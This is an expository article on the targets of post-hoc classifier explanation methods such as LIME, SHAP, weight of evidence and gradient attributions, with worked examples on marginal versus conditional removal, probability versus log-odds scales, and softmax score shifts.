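# What post-hoc explanations of classifiers explain: marginal, conditional and generative targets

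## Posteriors, likelihoods and feature attributions

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case, such as a patient's symptoms or a loan applicant's records, and returns a probability for each possible class. A post-hoc explanation method takes an already trained classifier and one input, and returns a number for each feature, which people usually read as the feature's share in the prediction. The best-known methods are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. A less common approach uses the weight of evidence, an older statistical quantity that compares how probable the observed features are under competing classes.

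All of these methods produce lists of the same shape, but the lists mostly estimate different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, because each one defines importance through its own mathematical choices. Two lists can therefore disagree without either containing an error. To judge whether a list is accurate, a reader needs to know its target, the mathematical quantity that its numbers describe or divide up. Identifying the target takes some elementary probability and one formula from game theory.

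### Bayes' rule in log-odds form

Here x is the input and y is the class. The *prior* P(y) is the probability of class y before observing x. The *class likelihood* P(x | y) is the probability of the input x among cases of class y (a probability density if the features are continuous). The *posterior* P(y | x) is the probability of class y given x, which a classifier normally returns.

Bayes' rule connects them: P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y) / P(x). The denominator is the overall probability of the input. It is the same for every class, so it cancels when one divides the rule for one class by the rule for another, and taking logarithms then turns the remaining product into a sum. With two classes, 1 and 0:

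log [P(y=1 | x) / P(y=0 | x)] = log [P(y=1) / P(y=0)] + log [P(x | y=1) / P(x | y=0)]

The left side is the posterior log-odds. The right side is the sum of the prior log-odds and the log ratio of the class likelihoods, which is the weight of evidence that x provides for class 1. A log-odds of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and positive values favour class 1. The logarithms are natural, so a log-odds of L corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

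*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a fever that is twice as common among patients with flu as among patients without it. The weight of evidence is log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the base rate of flu. If 10% of a doctor's patients have flu, the fever raises the log-odds from a prior of log(1/9) = −2.20 to −1.50, and the probability from 10% to 18%. During an epidemic in which half of the patients have flu, the same fever raises the probability from 50% to 67%. The fever adds 0.69 to the log-odds in both cases, but it adds 8 percentage points to the probability in the first and 17 in the second.

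### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, define a generative classifier as one that models the joint probability of inputs and labels, then applies Bayes' rule to obtain the posterior. In practice this means modelling the class likelihood and the prior. A discriminative classifier models the posterior directly, or maps inputs directly to labels, without assuming how the inputs are distributed. Of the two, only a generative classifier can generate artificial inputs or measure how typical an input is of its class.

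Logistic regression and naive Bayes are the textbook pair. In logistic regression the posterior log-odds are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, and a fitting procedure chooses all the weights together so that the resulting posteriors match the labels. Naive Bayes starts from the assumption that the features are independent of one another within each class. The class likelihood then splits into a product with one factor per feature, and as Terner, Petersen and Wang (2025), in *Discriminative classification with generative features*, write it out, the log-odds become

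prior log-odds + log [P(x₁ | y=1) / P(x₁ | y=0)] + log [P(x₂ | y=1) / P(x₂ | y=0)] + …

If a feature has a normal distribution with the same variance in both classes, its term in the log odds is linear in that feature, with a slope equal to the difference between the two class means divided by the variance. Naive Bayes then has exactly the form of logistic regression, with each weight computed from one feature alone. The 2023 paper *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* notes that if the variances depend on the class, the boundary between the classes is no longer linear and the two methods can no longer be compared fairly.

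Whether logistic regression or naive Bayes predicts better depends on the amount of training data. Ng and Jordan proved that logistic regression has an error at least as low as that of naive Bayes with enough training data, but that it may need a number of examples proportional to the number of features to reach that level. Under some conditions, naive Bayes gets close to its own limiting error with a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

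The labels "generative" and "discriminative" are a little less firm than this suggests. *Using the Naive Bayes as a discriminative classifier* (Azeraf, 2020) shows that naive Bayes also fits the definition of a discriminative classifier, and that logistic regression is a special case of naive Bayes used this way. The labels can thus describe how someone arrives at a posterior, and it may not be possible to tell which method they used from the posterior alone.

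### A two-feature example

Suppose there are two equally likely classes and two features, x₁ and x₂. Within each class, both features are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The means of (x₁, x₂) are (0.8, 0) in class 1 and (−0.8, 0) in class 0. For example, x₁ could be a sensor reading that depends on the class and background noise, and x₂ could be a reading from a second sensor that picks up some of the same noise but doesn't depend on the class.

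For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₀ and a common covariance matrix Σ, the squared terms in the log ratio of the class likelihoods cancel, which leaves

(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − ½(μ₁ + μ₀))

Here the midpoint of the means is (0, 0) and their difference is (1.6, 0). The covariance matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 off it, so its determinant is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and the first column of its inverse is (1/0.64, −0.6/0.64) = (1.5625, −0.9375). Multiplying by 1.6 gives (2.5, −1.5). The prior log-odds are zero because the classes are equally likely, and the posterior log-odds are therefore

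f(x) = 2.5·x₁ − 1.5·x₂

For the input (1, 1) this comes to 1.0, which corresponds to a posterior of 0.73 for class 1.

The feature x₂ has a negative weight even though its distribution is the same in both classes, and a second derivation shows why. Among cases with x₂ = 1, the average of x₁ is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 in class 1 and −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 in class 0, with a variance of 0.64 in both. The actual value x₁ = 1 is 0.4 from the class-1 average and 1.2 from the class-0 average, so the log ratio is (1.2² − 0.4²) / (2 · 0.64) = 1.0, as before. A high x₂ is a sign that noise has pushed x₁ upwards, and the negative weight corrects for this. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable.

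This f has the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, about 16%. Since f is linear, logistic regression arrives at it given enough data. Naive Bayes does not, because its term for x₂ is zero everywhere. Its log-odds are 1.6·x₁, and its error rate stays at about 21% however much data one collects. For the input (1, 1) its posterior is 0.83, which is too confident. Terner and colleagues propose a hybrid that keeps the naive Bayes terms but uses logistic regression to choose a weight for each. They state that it can recover the best possible classifier when normal classes differ in their means and share a covariance matrix. That is not true of every such case, because in this example the term for x₂ is zero whatever its weight. Normal discriminant analysis, a generative classifier that models the correlation, does recover f. Ng and Jordan list it as the generative partner of logistic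 regression for normally distributed inputs. A generative and a discriminative classifier can therefore produce the same f.

The 1.0 can be divided between the features in at least two ways. Since f is a sum, we could give each feature its own term, 2.5 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂. But knowing only that x₂ = 1 tells us nothing about the class, which suggests giving zero to x₂ and the whole 1.0 to x₁. Both attributions sum to 1.0, so to choose between them we have to decide what the classifier's output would have been if a feature had been missing.

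### Three choices in removing a feature

An attribution assigns each feature a number meant to represent its share in a single prediction. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examined 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. Some of them describe a whole dataset instead of one prediction, and some return a subset of important features instead of numbers. The paper found that all 26 simulate removing features and measure the effect, and that three choices specify each method.

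One choice is how to remove a feature. Most classifiers need a value for every feature, so something has to stand in for the missing ones. Some methods put in zeros or a fixed default such as a grey pixel, and others blur part of an image. Many draw replacement values at random and average the outputs. The result is a value function v(S), the output ascribed to the model when only the features in the set S are known. With *marginal removal* the replacements come from the overall distribution of the missing features, whatever the known ones are:

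v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here E is the average over the random draws, x_S are the known values and X_rest the random replacements. With *conditional removal* the replacements come from cases that match the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose a model uses age and height, and the patient is eight years old. Removing height marginally means filling in heights from the whole population, so most of the resulting patients are eight-year-olds as tall as adults. Removing it conditionally means filling in the heights of other eight-year-olds. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree in general only if the features are independent, and that the choice of value function is often the most consequential one in methods that use Shapley values.

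The next choice is which output to explain. It can be the probability of a class, the log-odds, or the model's loss on one case or a whole dataset. This choice changes the total to divide among the features, even for the same prediction. In the two-feature example, the log-odds rise from an average of 0 to 1.0, while the probability rises from an average of 0.50 to 0.73, so the total is 1.0 in log-odds and 0.23 in probability.

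The remaining choice is how to summarise. With d features there are 2^d possible sets S, far too many to show to anyone. The simplest summary is the drop in output after removing one feature from the full set. One can also start with nothing and record the change when a single feature comes in, or fit an additive model to the outputs for many different sets, as LIME does, or compute Shapley values. Five of the 26 methods give an idea of the range:

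| Method | What replaces a missing feature | Output | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zero | Prediction | Effect of removing one feature |
| LIME, for tables of data | Draws that depend on the original value | Prediction | Coefficients of an additive model |
| KernelSHAP, a practical version of SHAP | Draws from the overall distribution | Prediction | Shapley value |
| Prediction difference analysis | Draws given the known features | Prediction | Effect of removing one feature |
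| SAGE, which describes a whole dataset | Draws given the known features | Loss over the dataset | Shapley value |

The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them. A reader may therefore be unable to tell from a method's name what its numbers mean. For example, Covert and colleagues list SHAP under both marginal and conditional removal, because the 2017 paper defines it with conditional distributions while the standard software uses marginal ones by default. Weight of evidence is not among the 26 methods.

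### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised his formula in 1953 for sharing out the earnings of a group of cooperating players. In an explanation the features take the place of the players and v(S) the place of the earnings. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/d) · Σₛ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d−1, |S|)

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. The bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the features in S. The formula averages this change over all sets of a given size, and then over all sizes. An equivalent recipe is to add the features one at a time in a random order, note the change when i comes in, and average over all orders.

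With two features there are only two orders, and the formula reduces to

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

φ₂ = ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({1})]

where ∅ is the empty set, with no feature known. The shares always add up to v({1,2}) − v(∅), a property that game theorists call efficiency. Features that produce equal changes in every set get equal shares, and a feature that never changes v gets zero. If v is the sum of two value functions, each share is the sum of the shares under the two. No other rule has all of these properties together, which is much of the reason for the formula's popularity. They are properties of the division, though, and give no help in choosing v.

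The example makes it plain how much depends on that choice. On the log-odds scale v({1,2}) is 1.0. Both features average zero over all cases, so v(∅) is 0 under marginal and conditional removal alike. Putting these in gives

φ₁ = ½ + ½[v({1}) − v({2})]

φ₂ = ½ − ½[v({1}) − v({2})]

The shares now depend only on the gap between v({1}) and v({2}). A gap of 4 gives shares of 2.5 and −1.5, and a gap of 1 gives 1.0 and 0. Because the classifier has no output for an input with a missing feature, whoever designs the explanation has to set the gap.

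### The claim about posteriors and likelihoods

According to Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, most post-hoc methods explain the posterior P(y | x). LIME approximates it near the input with a simpler model, and SHAP measures how dropping features changes it. Weight of evidence, by contrast, concerns the class likelihood P(x | y), the probability of the input or of some of its features given a class. They call the relationship between the two kinds of explanation "akin to the relationship between generative and discriminative models". They add that the explanations coincide for some simple classifiers, such as logistic regression, but not in general, and that their units differ even when they highlight the same features.

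Bayes' rule implies that, for a given prior, the posterior log-odds and the log ratio of the class likelihoods differ only by a constant. In the two-feature example the constant is zero, and both are 1.0. On this scale, you therefore cannot tell from the total whether a method is explaining a posterior or a likelihood. Any real difference must come from how the method divides the total among the features and from the distributions it needs to do so.

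The word "conditional" is confusing here because it has two senses. Conditional removal uses the distribution of some features given other features, without conditioning on the class. A class likelihood is the distribution of features given the class. In the example, x₂ averages 0.28 among all cases with x₁ = 1, but 0 among all cases of class 1. Conditioning on both x₁ = 1 and class 1 gives an average of 0.12. Usage of "conditional likelihood" also varies. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use it for P(x | y), while Ng and Jordan use it for P(y | x).

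## Which output is explained: probability, log-odds or raw class score

A neural network has a third output to explain besides the probability and the log-odds. It computes a raw score for each class and derives the probabilities from these scores. Machine-learning papers call the raw scores logits, a word statisticians use for the log-odds.

### Probability and log-odds

Many explanation methods for neural networks use the gradient, which lists how fast an output changes as each feature increases slightly. In the two-feature example, the log-odds are 2.5·x₁ − 1.5·x₂, so their gradient is the same everywhere. The gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by p(1 − p), a factor that shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain.

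| Input | Log-odds | Probability | Gradient of log-odds | Gradient of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.731 | (2.5, −1.5) | (0.49, −0.29) |
| (3, 1) | 6 | 0.998 | (2.5, −1.5) | (0.006, −0.004) |

At (3, 1) the probability gradient suggests that neither feature matters. This is correct in the sense that a small change in either sensor reading would barely move the probability of 0.998, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know why the classifier is so confident.

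At any one input, the log-odds and probability gradients give the same ratio between the features, but the ratios differ for larger changes. Resetting x₁ from 3 to its average of 0 lowers the log-odds by 7.5 and the probability by 0.82. Resetting x₂ from 1 to 0 raises the log-odds by 1.5 and the probability by 0.002. So x₁ has 5 times the effect of x₂ on the log-odds and more than 400 times the effect on the probability.

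*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of models that decide in a single pass, describes an emergency patient whose notes contain two redundant warning signs. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The audit treats the small change in probability as a distortion and uses a log-odds version of KernelSHAP to avoid it. This assumes that the reader wants to know about evidence. A hospital that admits everyone with a probability above 0.9 would admit this patient with or without the second sign, so the small change in probability is the right result for that purpose.

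The scale also matters when a method averages over replacement values. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) considers log-odds that are 0 or 4 with equal probability. Their average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The corresponding probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, average 0.74, which is equivalent to log-odds of 1.05. Two value functions can therefore differ even if they use the same model and replacements.

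Software may determine which output is explained without the user noticing. In *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026), the SHAP software returned attributions for log-odds for two kinds of model and for probabilities for the rest. The study converted each model's attributions to shares of that model's total. This gives them common units, but a share of a log-odds total still explains a different output from a share of a probability total.

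*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measures how much the choice of scale changes explanations of the language model OLMoE. The paper ranks the words and word pieces in 120 prompts using Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a blank input to the real one. For the same output, the rank correlation between explanations was 0.57 for raw score and log-probability, 0.62 for raw score and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability. Explanations of the last two can differ, even though a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together, because the gradient of the probability is p times that of its logarithm. Parts of the path where p is high therefore count for more when probability is explained. Some of the disagreement may also be numerical error. In a related test on 60 of the questions, the sum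 of the attributions differed from the total change in raw score by a median of 47% to 121%, depending on the number of steps along the path.

### A function that the softmax cancels

The softmax is the formula that turns raw scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

P(y=i | x) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose we add the same function g(x) to every score. Each exponential then gains a factor e^(g(x)), which cancels:

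e^(zᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ + g) = e^g · e^(zᵢ) / (e^g · Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Whatever g is, the posterior at every input, the predictions and the training loss stay the same, but the gradient of each raw score changes by the gradient of g.

In the two-feature example, the scores could be f/2 for class 1 and −f/2 for class 0, where f is the log-odds, since the softmax of this pair gives the original posterior. The gradient of the class-1 score is then (1.25, −0.75). Adding 10·x₂ to both scores changes this gradient to (1.25, 9.25) but leaves the predictions unchanged. The feature x₂ now seems to be by far the strongest evidence for class 1. A raw-score explanation can therefore describe something that the posterior does not determine.

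Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made this kind of change to VGG19, a standard image classifier. They added up the activations in the top-left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score. Then they applied Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to draw a heatmap over the image. For photographs of a soccer ball and of a dog, the raw-score heatmaps moved to the top-left corner, while the predictions and the heatmaps based on probabilities did not change. Further training wouldn't remove the alteration, because the loss doesn't depend on the added term.

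This is a proof of concept on a few images, with a g chosen to mislead. GPT-2, an early language model, is an example without tampering. Its raw score for a target word is around −100, according to *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026). Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the whole raw score among the inputs, so here it would be dividing an arbitrary offset.

Explaining the probability avoids the problem but brings back the vanishing gradients. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, except for methods such as Grad-CAM that depend on the gradient at a single point. They also tried log-probabilities and mostly saw little difference. This is unsurprising for confident predictions, because with two classes the gradient of log p is 1 − p times the gradient of the log-odds, so it is also almost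 zero at (3, 1). *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method for language models, uses raw scores for the same reason, but it misses components that suppress an answer.

### Class scores as an implicit model of the inputs

If the posterior leaves raw-score gradients open, it is puzzling that they so often highlight the object in a picture. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, proposed that they describe a generative model hidden inside the classifier. Define a joint density

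P(x, y=i) = e^(zᵢ(x)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Applying Bayes' rule to this density gives exactly the softmax, so the raw scores are log joint densities up to a constant. It follows that

log P(x | y=i) = zᵢ(x) − log Z − log P(y=i)

Only the first term on the right depends on x, so the gradient of a raw score is the gradient of the log class likelihood under the implicit model. Srinivas and Fleuret assume equally likely classes, but the gradient is the same without that assumption.

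This also gives the free function g a meaning. Since P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x), choosing g amounts to choosing P(x), the overall distribution of the inputs, which the posterior does not determine. In the two-feature example at (1, 1), the true log densities have gradients of (0.625, −1.375) for class 1 and (−1.875, 0.125) for class 0. Using them as scores gives the same posterior as the scores ±f/2, but a different class-1 gradient. The scores ±f/2 don't correspond to any density, because e^(f/2) grows without limit over the plane and Z would be infinite. This problem doesn't arise with pixel values, because their range is fixed.

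Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that raw-score gradients are informative to the extent that the implicit P(x | y) resembles the real one. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network in four ways on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was ordinary training. The second added score matching, a penalty that pulls the gradients of the implicit log density towards those of the data. The third, which they call anti-score-matching, pushed the two sets of gradients apart, and the fourth penalised large gradients. To judge each implicit model, they generated images by following the gradient of a class score upwards from random inputs, then checked whether a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

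| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They then replaced the pixels ranked least relevant by the gradients with the average pixel value and recorded the accuracy. Accuracy fell least for the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks and most for the anti-score-matched one. The first two networks might simply be better at classifying altered images, so a second test used the gradients of all four networks to explain the ordinary network. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks again did better than the ordinary network's own.

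These results fit the hypothesis, and the second test casts doubt on reading gradients as an account of one particular classifier. If another network's gradients identify the dispensable pixels better than the classifier's own, they probably carry a lot of information about the images themselves. The cause is less clear. The gradient penalty produced the most recognisable images without an explicit density objective, so smoothness may explain much of the effect. The ordinary network also assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, which makes it a poor model of the data. Srinivas and Fleuret couldn't say why ordinary training should align the implicit model with the data, and they advise against using raw-score gradients for interpretation.

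In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) give a later account that drops the emphasis on the whole data distribution. They argue that gradients look meaningful when a network is less sensitive to changes that lead away from realistic images, and that the important part of an image is the "signal", which carries information about the class. They state a theorem that the gradients of an optimal classifier ignore the rest of the image, the "distractor", which they define as independent of the class. The two-feature example contradicts the theorem in this form, because x₂ is independent of the class but the optimal log-odds have a slope of −1.5 in x₂. The conclusion holds if the distractor is also independent of the signal within each class.

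Raw scores are less problematic in a generatively trained classifier, such as normal discriminant analysis. The fitted model includes the log joint densities, and explaining them is a way of explaining P(x | y).

### Contrasts between classes

The standard reply to the shift argument is to explain the difference between two class scores, zₐ − z_b. The function g cancels in this difference, which equals log [P(y=a | x) / P(y=b | x)], so the posterior fully determines it. With two classes, it is the log-odds. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) makes the same point about the weights of networks that compute class scores linearly in the last layer. Adding one vector to the weights of every class leaves the posterior unchanged, so only the differences between classes matter.

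With more than two classes, one has to choose which difference to explain, and each choice can give a different correct answer. Suppose a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for wolf and 0.1 for cat, and that a small increase in some feature changes their scores at rates of 2, 2 and −1. The feature contributes 0 to "dog rather than wolf" and 3 to "dog rather than cat". For "dog rather than anything else", we weight wolf and cat by their relative probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, and get 2 − (0.75 · 2 − 0.25 · 1) = 0.75.

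The gradient of a probability already contains this weighted contrast. For a target class t,

gradient of Pₜ = Pₜ(1 − Pₜ) · [gradient of zₜ − Σₛ αₛ · gradient of zₛ], with αₛ = Pₛ / (1 − Pₜ)

where the sum runs over the other classes. The bracket is the gradient of the log-odds of t against all its rivals together. Since the weights depend on the input, the same explanation method can compare a dog mainly with wolves in one photograph and mainly with cats in the next.

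Wang and Wang proposed the weighted contrast as an explanation method in 2022, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated their experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They altered images slightly in the direction of four gradients, using nine networks. Following the gradient of the raw score, or of its contrast with the average of the other classes, raised the raw score. Following the gradient of the weighted contrast, or of the contrast with only the strongest rival, raised the probability and the accuracy. An explanation that cancels g, the part of the gradient shared by all classes, therefore doesn't necessarily follow the probability. On a classifier of bird species, the average contrast gave almost the same heatmaps as the raw score, which suggests that g was small in that network.

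Another test on the bird classifier used images in which the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. With the probabilities of the two leading species rescaled to sum to 1, the first averaged 0.712 and the second 0.288. Keeping only the regions that Grad-CAM marked as positive for the first species, and blurring the rest, raised its average to 0.747 when Grad-CAM was applied to raw scores and 0.858 when it was applied to the weighted contrast. Doing the same for the second species raised its average to 0.461 and 0.759. The weighted contrast does clearly better, but the test measures the balance between two species, which is close to what the contrast describes. It doesn't show that raw scores are worse for other purposes, such as finding everything in the image that looks like a bird.

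### Attributions on the probability simplex

A single number per feature can describe only one contrast. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, instead give each feature a vector that covers all of them. The simplex is the set of all probability lists that add up to 1. With three classes, two coordinates specify a point on it:

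(1/√2) · log(p₁/p₂) and √(2/3) · log(√(p₁p₂)/p₃)

One coordinate compares class 1 with class 2, and the other compares class 3 with classes 1 and 2 together. Applying the Shapley formula to these coordinates gives each feature an arrow, and together the arrows lead from the average prediction to the actual one. Noé and colleagues prove that this is the only way to divide the difference among the features that satisfies the simplex versions of linearity, symmetry and efficiency.

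In one example, a classifier identifies an iris as *versicolor* rather than *setosa* or *virginica*. The arrows for petal width and petal length are 1.27 and 1.02 long, and those for the two sepal measurements are 0.36 and 0.28. The petal length arrow has almost no component in the *virginica* direction (0.01), so this feature mainly favoured *versicolor* over *setosa*. Calculating Shapley values for each class's log-odds against the rest would also give correct totals, but the intermediate steps could correspond to probabilities that don't add up to 1.

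The approach's explanations become harder to read as the number of classes grows. Four classes need a three-dimensional plot, and with more than four the user has to choose which groups of classes to compare. The estimation algorithm also assumes that the features are independent, and Noé and colleagues describe their experiments as proofs of concept. For language models, which have thousands of possible output words, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) offers separate explanations for one word's raw score, the whole distribution and the model's confidence.

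In *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025) show that Bayes' rule becomes vector addition in such coordinates. The posterior equals the prior plus a vector of log ratios between class likelihoods. The prior is the same for every input, so subtracting the average prediction removes it. The total to be divided on this scale is therefore the same whether one explains the posterior or the likelihood, for many classes as well as for two.

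## What LIME's coefficients estimate

LIME explains a classifier by fitting a simple linear model to its outputs on artificial cases, not by dividing up a total. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Their meaning depends on which artificial cases LIME creates and how it represents them as inputs to the linear model.

### The algorithm

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguish the features that a classifier uses from the *interpretable features* that a person sees. A text classifier may turn each word into a long list of numbers, but the explanation only records whether the word is present. Each interpretable feature is 1 if some component of the original case is present and 0 if it is absent, so the original case is a list of ones. LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

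Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the artificial cases z, each represented by a list z′ of zeros and ones. The classifier's output f(z) is normally the probability of one class. The weight π(z) is larger for cases that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of g. In the original version, g is linear and Ω allows at most K non-zero coefficients. An exact solution would take too long, so the algorithm selects K features with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then estimates their coefficients by least squares.

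The public software has a version for tables of data, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out in detail. With the default settings and no feature selection, it works as follows:

1. Split each feature into four bins at the quartiles of a training set. An interpretable feature is 1 if a value lies in the same bin as the original value.
2. Create 5,000 artificial cases. For each feature of each case, pick one of the four bins at random, then draw a value from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of the bin.
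3. Run the classifier on every artificial case.
4. Give each case the weight e^(−m/2ν²), where m is the number of features that lie outside the original bins. The kernel width ν controls how quickly the weights fall, and its default is √(0.75·d) for d features.
5. Fit the linear model by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. With 5,000 cases the penalty makes almost no difference.

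The default weights are barely local. A case that shares no bin with the original has m = d, and its weight is e^(−2/3) ≈ 0.51 however many features there are. The most distant cases therefore count about half as much as the nearest ones.

For text, the interpretable features are the distinct words of the document. LIME draws the number of words to remove, picks that many at random and deletes every occurrence of them (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). For images, it splits the picture into *superpixels*, patches of similar colour, and switches each one off with probability ½ by painting it in its own average colour or in a fixed one. In both versions, a perturbed sample's weight depends only on the share of distinct words or patches removed. At the default width, the weight is 0.50 for a text that has lost half of its distinct words and 0.02 for one that has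 lost 90%.

The choice of components limits what an explanation can contain. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Switching patches on and off could not reveal that the model relies on the sepia tone, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

### The target

As the number of artificial cases grows, the coefficients converge to fixed values. Garreau and his co-authors proved this for tabular data, text and images, under mild conditions and without the penalty. LIME therefore estimates the coefficients of the best weighted linear fit to the classifier's output under LIME's sampling distribution.

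LIME's artificial cases don't follow the distribution of the data. The tabular version draws each feature independently, so the cases don't preserve correlations in the training set. As with marginal removal, they can include eight-year-olds as tall as adults. The coefficients therefore partly reflect the classifier's behaviour on cases that never occur, and a dishonest developer can exploit this.

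The formulas become simple if the kernel is so wide that all cases have equal weight. For tables with p bins, Garreau and von Luxburg obtain

βⱼ = p/(p − 1) · (E[f | feature j in its original bin] − E[f])

In this limit, the coefficient of feature j is the average output with the feature inside its original bin minus the average output with it outside. For images, the coefficient of a patch is likewise the average output with the patch on minus the average with it off. Each coefficient therefore measures how much the presence of one component raises the classifier's output while all the others vary at random.

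Drawing the features independently changes the result in the two-feature example. In the real data, x₁ averages 0.6·x₂ among cases with a given x₂, so the average of 2.5·x₁ − 1.5·x₂ is zero at every value of x₂. Comparing real cases inside and outside a bin of x₂ would therefore show no difference in average log-odds. In LIME's artificial cases, x₁ is independent of x₂, so the same comparison shows the full negative effect of x₂.

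LIME's coefficients can help show what a classifier relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The largest coefficients belonged to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

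### Linear functions and vanishing coefficients

A linear function has known slopes, which makes it a good test. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a simplified tabular LIME with normally distributed samples and weights based on actual distance. Their formula for the coefficients can be rearranged into

βⱼ = (slope of f in feature j) · (mean of feature j inside its bin − mean outside it)

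where both means use LIME's weights. Each coefficient is proportional to the partial derivative, and a feature that the function ignores gets zero. However, the factor in the second bracket differs from feature to feature. For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight further unused features, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

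The factor can also be zero, when the weighted samples centre exactly on the middle of the bin, so that those to its left and right balance and the two means are equal. In the same example, reducing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 removed x₂ from the explanation for this reason but left x₁ in it. The surrogate's error at the case it explains is also generally bounded away from zero, even though f is linear.

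*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that, with the default weights, the kernel width does not affect the coefficients LIME assigns to a linear function. The choice of bins still affects them. Garreau and von Luxburg tested a linear function of ten features with training data spread evenly between −10 and 10. For a case near the centre, switching from four bins to five reduced all ten coefficients almost to zero, because the mean of the central bin equals the average of the other four.

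We can apply the default version, which uses quartile bins, to the log-odds of the two-feature example. The top quartile begins at 0.91 for x₁ and 0.67 for x₂, so the input (1, 1) is in the top bin for both.

| Input | Log-odds | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 5.8 | −2.8 |
| (3, 1) | 6.0 | 5.8 | −2.8 |
| (0.9, 1) | 0.75 | 1.5 | −2.8 |

The first two inputs get the same explanation because they share both bins. The third differs from the first by only 0.1, but its x₁ falls into the next bin, and x₂ seems to matter more than x₁. The coefficients add up to the output only by coincidence.

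For nonlinear functions, changing the kernel width can reverse the sign of a coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg observed this on a wine dataset. Mardaoui and Garreau found a review in which the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

The results for text are more reassuring. Mardaoui and Garreau considered a rule that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gives large coefficients to these three words and coefficients near zero to the rest. They also studied linear models based on TF-IDF scores, which are high for words that are frequent in a document but rare elsewhere. With a wide kernel, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's weight in the model and its TF-IDF score. The factor exceeds 1 because the scores are normalised within each document,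 so deleting some words raises the scores of the others.

### Slopes and contributions

A slope is the change in output per unit change in a feature. A contribution is the change in output when the feature moves from a baseline value to its actual value. For a linear function, the contribution equals the slope times this change in the feature, so unlike the slope, it depends on the baseline.

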